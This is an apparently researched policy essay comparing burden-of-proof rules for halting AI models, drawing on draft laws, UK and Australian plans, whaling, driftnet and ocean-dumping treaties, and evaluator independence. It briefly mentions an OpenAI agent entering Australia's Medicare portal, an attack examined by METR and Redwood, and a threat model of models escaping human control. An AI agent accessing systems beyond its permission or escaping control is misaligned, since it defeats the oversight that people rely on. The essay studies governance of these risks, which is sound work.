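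The middle rule looks best for a first extension. The agency can realistically show what the rule requires in three months, and evaluators have a reason to say what they are looking for. If the agency could use this rule repeatedly, though, it would become the third rule in practice. A drafter could allow one extension on this basis and require evidence of danger for the next. Someone who thinks missed dangers are much worse than false halts would prefer to put the burden on the developer at that stage instead.

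The agency's discretion also leaves it open to pressure from companies. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI accounted for much of the speedup. A developer therefore gives up more progress with each week it waits than it used to. Faster improvement also gives evaluators more to check in each new model.

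Häggström thinks all of this is far too little. He calculates that if control of AI will be lost after six more generations of models, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits would add only 84 days. The same calculation for Amodei's legal version gives 360 to 540 days. Both figures are probably too high even on Häggström's assumption, since developers would keep working with their older models during each wait. But he judges the waits only by the delay they cause. The benefit could be much larger if evaluators find a serious flaw during a wait and the law lets them act on it. Without that power, they could not stop the company from using the model once the wait ended.

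Others want Congress to go further. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and says he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to impose one. A permanent ban would set no burden of proof for lifting it. But somebody would still have to decide which systems were too powerful to control, and who bore the burden of proof would matter in close cases.

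### Where the essay and the draft bill disagree

Anthropic's draft and Amodei's principles differ most in how they treat a model that might be dangerous, but not soon. The draft would not let the government act against such a model, while the principles would let an agency block it if its risk was unacceptable or its safety had not kept up with its capabilities.

They also differ on state law. Amodei wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, since Amodei's leaves room for some overriding. But a state that wanted developers to prove safety would probably rely on outside evaluation to check the proof, and the draft might prevent the state from requiring it.

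Amodei may have changed his mind in the six weeks after the draft became public. Or the draft may contain what Anthropic thought Congress would pass, and the essay what Amodei would like. To learn which position the company would support, a legislator could ask it about a single case, such as the model with a disputed 10% chance of causing a billion-dollar attack.

### Plans in Britain and Australia

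In the UK, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called on 18 November for legal powers that the AI Security Institute lacks. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the recommendations. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that they used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them.

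The committee's report discusses safety evidence before release separately from the power to stop, and the two raise different questions about the burden of proof. It criticises the lack of mandatory, independently scrutinised safety assessments before companies deploy high-risk systems. Requiring these assessments would make the developer present evidence first, but the developer would have to prove safety only if an unconvincing assessment blocked deployment. If the company only had to submit an assessment, the regulator would still need to find a reason to intervene.

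The committee would let a new regulator stop risky training runs and tests for a time, delay or ban a model's release, and shut down services "where risks cannot be controlled". That last phrase is awkward as a legal test because, read strictly, it requires the regulator to prove that nobody can control the risk, which is harder than proving that the developer has not done so. The wording "where the developer has not shown that it can control the risks" would put the burden on the developer. The power to delay is probably the most useful in an unclear case, because the regulator can justify a delay by saying that it needs more time.

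The committee is clearer about who decides how much risk is acceptable. Ministers would set the limits, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. This avoids a weakness of Barten's treaty, which leaves that political choice to technical institutes. But ministers could raise a limit when an important company is about to exceed it.

The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session but cannot make the government introduce one. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that he would seek international agreement in four areas. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* lists the four, which include prompt reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts on how developers manage risk, but not a power to halt a model.

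Australia announced its plan to regulate frontier AI on 10 November, the day it published the recommendations of a review into the OpenAI agent that had entered its Medicare portal. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, frontier companies that want to operate there would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The government has not yet published a draft law or said which companies it would cover.

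A company could carry out all these duties without showing that its model was safe, and the announcement does not mention a power to halt a model. If the regulator can only impose penalties, it would normally have to prove that the company broke a duty. The government could make the plan much stricter by requiring companies that "wish to operate" to obtain a licence before offering a model to Australians.

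The government is also exploring limits on how officials may use incident information that companies volunteer. Such limits encourage companies to report early, but if they are too broad, a regulator could learn that a model is dangerous and be unable to use the best evidence against its developer. Parliament could avoid this by barring the information from penalty cases but allowing it in a decision to halt the model.

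### The burden in each text

| Text | Who must show what | To whom | Standard | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Developer: the model will not have or approach a hazardous capability | Itself, with a certificate to a state office | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | Training may go ahead, with extra duties |
| SB 1047, as vetoed | Attorney general: the developer failed to take reasonable care, or released a model with an unreasonable risk | A court | Probably preponderance of the evidence | Development and release continue |
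| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce: a foreseeable, near-term risk above the damage or casualty limit | A federal judge in Washington | Not public | Development and release continue |
| Amodei, unacceptable risk | Probably the agency: the risk is unacceptable | The agency itself, then perhaps a court | Left to the legislation | Work continues until the agency blocks it |
| Amodei, capability thresholds | Agency: the model has reached a threshold. Then probably the developer: safety has kept up | The agency | "Corresponding improvements" | Probably a halt once the model reaches the threshold |
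| Amodei, first 60 to 90 days | Nobody, once the model counts as significantly more capable | Nobody | None | The model may not help build its successors |
| Amodei, longer wait | The agency, which has discretion | Left to the legislation | Left to the legislation | The model may help build its successors once the existing period ends |
| UK committee | Developer: a safety assessment before deploying a high-risk system | Independent reviewers and a regulator | Acceptable risk set by ministers | Depends on whether an unconvincing assessment blocks deployment |
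| Australian plan | Probably the regulator: the company broke a duty | Undecided | Undecided | Probably, development and release continue |

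## Whaling, driftnets and dumping at sea

None of these bills and plans has yet halted a model, so they cannot show what happens in the years after the burden of proof shifts. The international rules on dumping waste at sea, driftnet fishing and whaling have a much longer record. In each case, governments first allowed the activity within limits, and anyone who wanted to stop it had to justify stopping. Later they stopped it, and anyone who wanted to resume had to persuade the other governments. AI treaty drafts that start from a ban would skip the first stage.

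### Reversing the list of wastes

The London Convention of 1972, formally the *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes*, bans dumping listed substances such as mercury and crude oil. Waste containing significant amounts of a second group, including arsenic and lead, needs a special permit. Everything else needs a general permit from the country where the ship loads. The *London Dumping Protocol* (1996) instead lists the waste that may be dumped. Its members must ban all dumping except for seven categories, such as dredged material, fish waste and old ships, and those need a permit.

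| Waste | Convention, as signed in 1972 | Protocol of 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Banned, except in traces | Banned, except in traces within a permitted category |
| A new chemical by-product on neither list | Allowed with a general permit | Banned |
| Mud dredged from a harbour | Allowed with a permit | Allowed with a permit, if the applicant supplies enough evidence |

If a chemical company had wanted to dump the by-product in 1975, when it had been little studied, the uncertainty would have favoured the company. Officials had to consider whether there was "an adequate scientific basis" for judging its effects, but the Convention did not require them to refuse if there wasn't one. A country that wanted a worldwide ban had to persuade two-thirds of the members present at a meeting, on scientific or technical grounds.

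Under the Protocol, the company could not get an ordinary permit even with excellent evidence that the by-product was harmless. Its government would first have to win a two-thirds vote to add a new category to the list. The same majority has been required since 1972, but it was originally needed to tighten restrictions on dumping rather than to loosen them.

The harbour authority comes closer to having to prove that dumping is safe. It must show that it has considered reusing, recycling or treating the mud, describe the mud's toxicity and how long its contaminants last, and predict the effects at the chosen site. If it cannot describe the mud well enough for it to be assessed properly, it may not dump it. Each country also sets an upper limit for harmful substances and may set a lower one. Mud above the upper limit may not be dumped unless treatment makes it acceptable, mud below the lower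 limit is of little concern, and mud in between needs closer study. But national officials judge the application, so a government may be deciding whether its own port can dump.

The Protocol's reversed list and permit rules put the burden of proof on the dumper. Its well-known "precautionary approach" would not shift the whole burden by itself. That clause requires preventive measures when there is "reason to believe" that waste is likely to cause harm, even without conclusive evidence. Somebody still has to give that reason, so the clause mainly lowers the standard for proving danger.

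A resolution from the IMO, the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaty, describes the reversal as a move away from assuming that the sea has an "assimilative capacity", an amount of waste it can safely absorb. Under that assumption, critics have to show that dumpers have exceeded the safe amount. By the 1990s most governments no longer wanted to rely on it.

The change was also less abrupt than the two texts suggest, because the Convention's members had reversed much of the list in practice before the Protocol was adopted. In 1990 they agreed to stop dumping industrial waste by the end of 1995, and in 1993 they made the ban binding. They exempted six kinds of waste, nearly the same as six of the Protocol's seven permitted categories.

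Even so, the Protocol came 24 years after the Convention and took over nine more years to come into force, in March 2006. It needed 26 countries to join, and eight years after its adoption IMO's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Consultative Meeting* (2004) counted 21.

### A temporary halt to radioactive dumping

Radioactive waste shows more clearly how the burden of proof moved. The original Convention banned only high-level waste. Britain, Belgium, Switzerland and the Netherlands dumped lower-level waste in the Atlantic, and Japan announced in 1979 that it would start in the Pacific. In 1983 the island states of Nauru and Kiribati asked for a complete ban. Members instead voted 19 to 6 to suspend dumping while experts studied it.

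The suspension was not binding, and Britain was among the six that voted against it. But British seamen and other transport workers refused to handle the waste, according to *Greenpeace and the Dumping of Wastes at Sea* (Parmentier, 1999), a campaigner's history of the dispute. The annual dumping stopped that year, although the legal ban took another decade.

The experts reported in 1985 that they lacked some of the information needed for a rigorous assessment. Under a rule requiring proof of danger, that would have ended the suspension. Members extended it instead, and IMO's *Resolution LDC.21(9) Dumping of Radioactive Wastes at Sea* called for studies of "whether it can be proven" that dumping would not harm human life or significantly damage the sea. Members had changed the question from whether dumping was dangerous to whether it could be proven safe, without amending the treaty.

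In 1993 members made the ban permanent for all radioactive waste above trace levels. McCullagh (1996), in *Russian Dumping of Radioactive Wastes in the Sea of Japan*, argues that they had no new scientific evidence of danger. He attributes the decision to three other events: in 1985 members agreed to consider political and social questions as well as science, in 1991 they adopted a precautionary approach, and in 1993 Russia admitted to decades of secret dumping. The Soviet total was about 2.5 million curies, almost twice the estimated total for all the other nuclear countries between 1946 and 1982. Less than a month before the vote, the Russian navy dumped another 900 tons in the Sea of Japan.

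Parmentier thinks the science did support a ban. He cites the final report of a second panel, which noted that radioactive material could spread across borders and that packages on the seabed would be hard to monitor or retrieve. The two accounts are compatible. The panel had found no new damage, but it had found reasons to think that people might miss a mistake and be unable to correct it, which is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the dumper.

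It may still have been a false halt. OSPAR, the commission that protects the north-east Atlantic, summarises a 1995 study that found no evidence of environmental harm from the low-level waste dumped there and put the public's exposure at 0.002% of the recommended limit. But this result covers only the amounts already dumped. According to Parmentier, Japan had planned to dump up to 100,000 curies a year, and in 1982 the United States considered sinking as many as 100 old nuclear submarines, with about 50,000 curies in each. The submarines alone would have contained twice the Soviet total.

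McCullagh's main objection is that countries had to keep the waste on land instead, where it might do more harm. Because the treaty was about the sea, it made nobody responsible for comparing land storage with dumping at sea, although the 1985 resolution had called for such a comparison. A regulator who halts an AI model has a similar problem if its users switch to a model from a less careful developer.

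The reversed list has also delayed an activity that may be useful. The Protocol bans the export of waste for dumping, which prevented countries from sending captured carbon dioxide abroad for storage under the seabed. Members adopted an amendment in 2009 to allow such exports, but it could not take effect until two-thirds of them ratified it. They did not agree to apply it provisionally until October 2019, according to ACOPS's *London Convention and its Protocol on the dumping of waste at sea*.

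Both sides tried to influence the evidence. Parmentier reports that members thought the first panel, appointed by the International Atomic Energy Agency, consisted almost entirely of people with an interest in dumping. The 1985 resolution contains no such accusation and includes thanks to the experts for their work. Governments chose the second panel, so the ban's opponents lost control of the expert advice. Greenpeace, a campaign group with a firm position of its own, took full part in the panel after Britain and France dropped their objections.

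The oil industry did better by staying out of the argument over evidence. The Convention exempted waste from offshore oil and gas production, and several delegations wanted the Protocol to end that exemption. Parmentier writes that countries which had hardly ever attended came to the final meeting in 1996 and threatened not to join the Protocol if it ended the exemption. The exemption stayed, so offshore operators have never had to prove under either treaty that this waste is safe.

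### Driftnets and the missing proof

The driftnet ban came much faster. In the late 1980s more than 1,000 ships were fishing the high seas with nets that could be over 48 kilometres long and also caught dolphins, seabirds and other animals. *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 44/225* (December 1989) recommended a moratorium by 30 June 1992. The moratorium need not be imposed in a region, or could be lifted there, if effective conservation measures based on "statistically sound analysis" prevented "unacceptable impact".

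This was a prove-safety rule with a delayed start. Fishing could continue for two and a half years, although fleets were supposed to stop expanding at once and to leave the South Pacific by July 1991. If nobody had produced the evidence by the deadline, the halt would begin. The resolution also required the fishing countries and the other countries concerned to make the analysis "jointly". That made it hard for a fishing country to rely on a favourable study of its own, but it gave opponents something close to a veto, because they could prevent an exemption by declining to agree on the analysis.

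The deadline did produce research. Countries pooled data on the North Pacific driftnet fisheries, and scientists reviewed the data in Canada in June 1991 and in Tokyo that November. In December, the UN General Assembly (1991) noted in Resolution 46/215 that the reviewers had "failed to conclude" that driftnet fishing had no adverse impact threatening the conservation of marine life. The Assembly called for a 50% cut in driftnet fishing by June 1992 and a worldwide moratorium by the end of that year.

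In 1989 the fishing countries had to prevent "unacceptable impact". In 1991 the Assembly objected that the evidence had not shown that the impact could be "fully prevented". Almost no fishing method could pass this much stricter test, since every net catches some animals unintentionally. The second resolution also did not repeat the offer to exempt a region that produced good evidence. Whether or not the fishing countries could have met the first standard, they would have had reason to complain that it changed after the results came in.

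The halt largely worked. Driftnet fishing in the South Pacific ended before its deadline. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which had the largest fleets, withdrew their ships from the high seas around the end of 1992, three years after the first resolution. UN General Assembly resolutions do not bind countries, but the United States was threatening trade sanctions. Some illegal fishing continued, including in the Mediterranean, and the Assembly was still calling for compliance in *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 53/33 on Large-scale Pelagic Drift-net Fishing* (1998).

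The regional halt risked moving the problem elsewhere. The Atlantic tuna commission, ICCAT (1990), worried that ships leaving the South Pacific would go to the Atlantic, and the Assembly's second resolution mentions attempts to expand in the Indian Ocean. A worldwide ban solved this, but it also stopped fisheries that might have been acceptable. The 1991 resolution treats all the fisheries alike, though some probably did much less damage than others. The Assembly acknowledged the harm to their crews.

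### The whaling review that changed nothing

A UN conference called for a ten-year pause in commercial whaling in 1972. The International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits under a 1946 treaty and had 14 members at the time, declined, preferring to manage each whale population separately. Over the next decade it reduced catches and tried a new management method, but the method required estimates that scientists often could not supply. Public anger grew, and many more countries joined the commission. In 1982, with 37 members present, it voted by the required three-quarters majority to set every commercial limit to zero from the 1985/86 season.

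In its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the International Whaling Commission promised a review "based upon the best scientific advice" and, by 1990, a comprehensive assessment of the halt's effects on whale populations. It would then consider setting other catch limits, but it did not say what evidence would end the halt. Some people took the 1990 date to mean that the halt would end that year. UK Parliament's *International Whaling Conference* records that an MP asked in 1985 whether Britain would support extending the zero limits "from 1990 to 1999". The minister, John MacGregor, replied that the limits were already "of indefinite duration".

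The voting rule made the 1982 whaling ban very hard to end. A little over a quarter of the votes, or ten if all 37 members voted, could have blocked the ban, and once it was adopted the same share could block its removal. Supporters of whaling could therefore win the scientific argument, and even a clear majority of the votes, and still fail to lift the ban.

The scientists did much of what the Commission had asked. They designed a new way to set catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure, which the Commission accepted in 1994, though they did not finish assessing every population by 1990. The procedure needs only records of past catches and estimates of current whale numbers. It allows no catch from a population that it estimates to be below 54% of its original size. Above that, a less certain estimate produces a smaller catch limit, and after about eight years without a new survey the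 limit shrinks each year. The scientists tested the procedure in simulations of a century of whaling, including some with incorrect catch records.

This assigns the burden more precisely than a yes-or-no rule does. Whalers bear it in proportion to how much doubt there is, and they can reduce that doubt by paying for better surveys.

The Commission nevertheless kept the limits at zero. It wanted a system of inspectors and observers first, and talks on that system broke down in 2006. The chairman of its scientific committee had resigned in protest in 1993 after the Commission refused to adopt the procedure his committee had unanimously recommended. Japan repeatedly asked for small exceptions, and members refused its request for 50 minke whales for its coastal villages (International Whaling Commission, 2000). In 2018 Japan proposed a return to commercial whaling and lost by 41 votes to 27.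 It left the Commission on 30 June 2019 and restarted commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, while ending its hunts in the Antarctic.

On one reading, the ban stayed in place after its scientific condition had been met. Members had justified it by scientific uncertainty, but when their own scientists found a cautious way to deal with that uncertainty, members asked for something else. Some whale populations could almost certainly have supported a small hunt. Governments such as Australia's opposed commercial whaling whatever the numbers, so no assessment would have changed their votes.

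The other reading is that inspection was a sensible condition because whalers had cheated. In the 1990s Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had killed about 180,000 whales without properly reporting them. In the Southern Hemisphere, the fleets reported killing about 2,700 humpbacks but had killed more than 48,000. Catch records are one of the procedure's two inputs, and a catch limit does not protect whales if fleets ignore it. Japan had also continued to hunt whales under an exemption for research, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice found that its main Antarctic programme was not for the purposes of scientific research.

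The second reading justifies demanding inspectors, and I think it is a good answer to anyone who wanted whaling to resume in 1994. It is less convincing as a defence of how the Commission behaved over the following decades. If some members would have voted against whaling even with an inspector on every ship, the inspection talks were not really about the condition for ending the halt. Influence shifted from the scientists to the voting blocs, and both sides encouraged sympathetic countries to join because the outcome depended more on votes than on whale numbers.

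The Commission probably made mistakes in both directions. Before 1982 it missed a very serious danger and allowed hunting that devastated several species. Afterwards it probably stopped some sustainable whaling. But the second mistake did less harm and was easier to reverse, since a whale that isn't caught one year can generally still be counted or caught the next.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for an AI treaty is that a review date does not end a halt. The halt on whaling had a review date, and the ban on dumping radioactive waste is reviewed every 25 years. IMO's *Governments reaffirm commitment to protect marine environment* (2016) reports that members completed the first review and kept the ban. Governments that want a conditional AI halt need to write down what evidence would end it, who would judge that evidence, and what happens if the judges cannot agree. They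 should also ask each other whether any evidence would be enough, because a government that wants a permanent ban can sign a conditional one and then vote against every application.

The voting rule deserves as much attention as the burden of proof, because requiring a large majority protects whatever is already in place, whether or not that is cautious. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, training continues until institutes find an unacceptable risk, so requiring three-quarters of them to agree would make a halt rare. In a treaty that starts from a ban, the same requirement would make the ban nearly permanent. Drafters could require a smaller majority to end a halt if an agreed test has been met than if it has not.

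Countries can also leave or refuse to be bound. Norway objected to the whaling decision and resumed commercial hunting in 1993, and Russia objected to the radioactive waste ban. The rules survived because one country's whaling in its own waters does limited damage to whales elsewhere. An AI treaty could withstand far fewer exceptions. If a model could escape human control, a single country outside the treaty might create the danger that all the others had accepted restrictions to avoid.

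Most of the countries that voted for the environmental halts also gave up little. Only a few countries were dumping radioactive waste in 1983, and they could store it on land instead. Driftnet crews could use other gear, and whale oil had substitutes. The countries that would lose most from an AI halt are also the most powerful, and a more capable model has no obvious substitute. It is therefore risky to predict from the driftnet case that governments could stop AI in three years.

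Even three years might be too slow. If the length of task that AI models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow 512-fold in that time. The dumping Protocol took more than nine years to come into force. The informal halts were much faster, and the 1983 suspension of radioactive dumping is perhaps the best precedent for AI. Governments agreed to stop while they studied the problem, without first amending the treaty. But the suspension worked partly because dockside workers could enforce it, and they couldn't do the same for AI models, which don't have to be loaded onto ships.

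Ships, nets and barrels are fairly easy to see. Greenpeace could follow a dumping vessel in a rubber boat, and coastguard aircraft could look for driftnets, but the Soviet Union still concealed both its dumping and its whaling for decades. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but a company can copy a finished model, which makes it harder to track than a whaling fleet. Cheating was common even when the evidence was as large as a 40-tonne whale, so an AI treaty probably needs inspectors in place before it relies on what developers report.

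Damage to whale and fish populations usually builds up over years, and a regulator who acts late can often still save them. A rule that requires proof of danger before restricting an activity therefore leaves some time to notice a mistake, though governments have often wasted that time. AI might do its worst harm suddenly, which strengthens the case for putting the burden of proof on developers. For the same reason, the slow recovery of whales under a ban is weak evidence about whether an AI halt would come in time.

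Halts also differ in how much evidence can be gathered while they last. Scientists can survey whales whether or not anybody hunts them, so the Commission knew more about many populations after twenty years of zero catch limits than before. Stopping AI training would leave researchers free to study existing models, but not the stronger ones that the halt kept from being built. The halt to driftnet fishing is a closer comparison, because much of the data came from observers on the fishing boats, and that source ended when the fishing stopped.

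The whaling scientists' procedure would be the most attractive one to borrow. An AI regulator could let a developer use a model more widely as the evidence improved, and automatically narrow that permission if the developer stopped testing. But the whaling procedure rests on about a century of catch records and a reasonable understanding of how whale populations grow. Nobody has a comparable formula for turning a model's test results into a safe level of use, so for now the regulator would have to use its own judgment to decide how much use to allow at each stage.

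## Who controls the evidence and the criteria

In the dispute over radioactive dumping, opponents of a ban lost control of the expert advice once governments chose a second panel. AI evaluators depend even more on the parties they judge, because a developer owns the model, the computers it runs on and most of the records of what it has done. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where innovation is fast, industry knows more than its regulators and a few companies hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions, but the form of capture will probably depend on who bears the burden of proof.

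### How a developer could bend each rule

Under a prove-danger rule, the developer prevails if nobody finds evidence of danger. The developer can limit evaluators' time and access and confine them to a narrow question. When METR and Redwood examined the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI asked them to look at only one week. A developer may also prefer not to test for danger itself. If the law requires it to report dangerous results but not to run the tests, a company that never studies whether its model helps beginners make weapons has nothing to report. Evaluators may also be reluctant to act, since a finding of danger starts a conflict with a powerful company, while a decision to keep watching does not.

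These tactics fail under a prove-safety rule, because missing evidence keeps the model off the market. The developer gains instead by choosing which evidence to submit. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing a noisy safety test. If the developer can run the test ten times in private and submit the best result, the chance of at least one pass is about 97%. In an experiment in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants playing researchers could use private information to pick a favourable sample before seeking an evaluator's approval. These participants always benefited from having this option.

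The developer can also try to influence the criteria. Weak criteria help every developer, but a market leader might support a rule that is strict for reasons unrelated to danger if it already meets the rule and its rivals would struggle to.

### Who pays for research and who can stop it

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model how a drug company persuades a regulator to approve a drug. The company pays for research a little at a time, and everyone sees the results. It profits from approval whether or not the drug is good, while the regulator wants to approve only good drugs. The company continues the research until the regulator is confident enough to approve, or until the results are so poor that more research isn't worth the cost.

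Let *q* be the regulator's confidence that the product is good, *B* the benefit of approving a good one and *H* the harm from approving a bad one. A regulator that has to decide immediately will approve if

*q* × *B* ≥ (1 − *q*) × *H*

If the harm is nine times the benefit, the regulator approves at 90% confidence.

To apply this to AI, suppose there are 100 models, half of them dangerous, and testing is free. The regulator approves a model once it is 90% confident that the model is safe. Each developer decides when to stop testing, and the regulator cannot ask for more, so developers stop as soon as they reach that threshold. All 50 safe models eventually reach it, but so do about six of the dangerous ones, because at 90% confidence one approved model in ten is dangerous. This happens even if no developer lies or hides a result.

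A developer could gain by shaping the criteria. If lobbyists persuade the regulator that the harm is only three times the benefit, it will approve models at 75% confidence, and by the same arithmetic about 17 of the 50 dangerous models will get through.

Henry and Ottaviani compare this arrangement with two others. In one, the regulator can keep asking for more research, so it demands higher confidence. Companies then give up sooner on products with poor early results, including some good products. In the other, the regulator commits to a standard before research starts. It does best to set that standard somewhat lower than it would otherwise demand, because companies are then willing to do more research. Both sides are better off than under open-ended demands. The driftnet fleets faced something like those open-ended demands when the UN General Assembly tightened its test after seeing their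 data.

If research is free, a regulator that commits in advance can avoid both kinds of mistake. But Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive enough, society does better if the company decides when to stop, because a regulator that doesn't pay for research demands too much of it. This is a fair warning against endless testing of ordinary products, but it is weaker for models that might cause a catastrophe, since few tests would be expensive compared with the damage.

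In the model, the product is initially off the market, which gives the company a reason to pay for research. A rule that allows an AI system unless someone proves it dangerous removes that reason. Someone else then has to pay for the research, and they still need the developer's permission to examine the system.

### Four kinds of evaluator

Under either rule, it matters who carries out the tests. The table compares four kinds of evaluator created or proposed in American and British policy.

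| Evaluator | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can end its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public institute in the UK or US | The government | Taxpayers | The company, usually by voluntary agreement | The government, or the company by withdrawing access |
| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | Probably the company | The company | The company |
| Auditor that a state registers or requires | Probably the company, within the state's rules | Probably the company | The company, though a law can compel it | The company by hiring another, or the state by disqualifying the auditor |
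| Evaluator embedded in a company | The company | Unsettled | The company | The company |

Public institutes are the evaluators most independent of AI companies, but a government can quickly change their purpose. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious security risks rather than bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce turned its own AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the department also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An institute with that task would be in an awkward position if a treaty required it to halt American models that foreign evaluators found dangerous.

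The White House accord of September 2026 relies on auditors that companies choose. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, whose reports will go to a board committee. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a common testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and set the standards themselves. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that President Trump called the approach "self-policing". The signatories therefore control both the evidence and the criteria, and a bad audit has no legal consequence.

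State law can strengthen auditors' position. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, provides for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and for people to report auditors' misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028. A register can keep out unqualified auditors, but a company can still look for the most lenient firm on it.

These audits also check compliance, which is narrower than safety. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment led by Scott Singer, explains that California's 2025 law lets companies design their own risk management and empowers public bodies to verify what they claim. An auditor who checks compliance with a company's own safety framework is applying criteria that the company wrote, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework.

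The report's list of contributors also shows how small this field is. One writer has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law. These moves don't show that their advice was biased, but many of the people who can judge an AI company's evidence may later want to work for one.

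### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic began giving outside evaluators access to its internal systems in October, starting with METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require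 narrow redactions, and METR can dispute a redaction publicly without revealing what it covers.

Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. While this requirement stands, Anthropic could in principle block an unfavourable review of one of the dangers most important to a treaty.

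OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible and welcomes the work, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The month before, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Embedded evaluators learn a good deal from talking to staff, so this fear could weaken their assessments even if the company never refuses a formal request. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

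### Karpf's objection

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that banks cooperate because they fear large fines. He argues that this kind of monitoring doesn't work without government force.

Karpf also doubts that the evaluators could stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf expects an evaluator who does the same work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that to eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, he thinks the money will come from funders with a stake in Anthropic's success. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

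Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria would exclude the worst conflicts, but they don't cover an evaluator's hope of a future job, and Anthropic decides whether an evaluator meets them. One of its evaluators is an AI business owned by Accenture, a consultancy that announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Accenture is big enough not to depend on the partnership, but it has an interest in keeping it.

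Karpf draws a historical comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. I think the case supports a slightly different lesson from his. American law already required audits of companies like Enron and made accounting fraud a crime. But Enron chose and paid its auditor, and also bought consulting from the same firm. Government force was not enough while the auditor had so much to lose by objecting. In response, Congress passed a law in 2002 that restricted the consulting auditors could sell to their clients and created a public body to inspect auditors. The White House accord has no equivalent of either measure.

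Monitoring without penalties can still do some good. METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that the company then said it had repaired, and a critical report can influence customers, employees and legislators. But Karpf is right that such monitoring cannot force a halt. If an embedded evaluator concludes that a model is dangerous, they can publish that conclusion, perhaps with redactions, but the company can keep running the model. Amodei's later principles for legislation would add the power to block.

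### Whether strict rules protect the leading companies

Critics often charge that the leading AI companies want strict rules in order to keep competitors out. The economist George Stigler described this kind of capture in 1971, arguing that established firms use regulation such as licensing to block new firms. Karpf makes a version of this charge when he says that Amodei wants governments to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

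*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews from January and February 2024: ten with people at civil society groups (four of them in Europe), five with academics and researchers, and two with a current and a former congressional staffer. Most interviewees worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all, for example by getting compute thresholds raised so that fewer models counted as advanced. Most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

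| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

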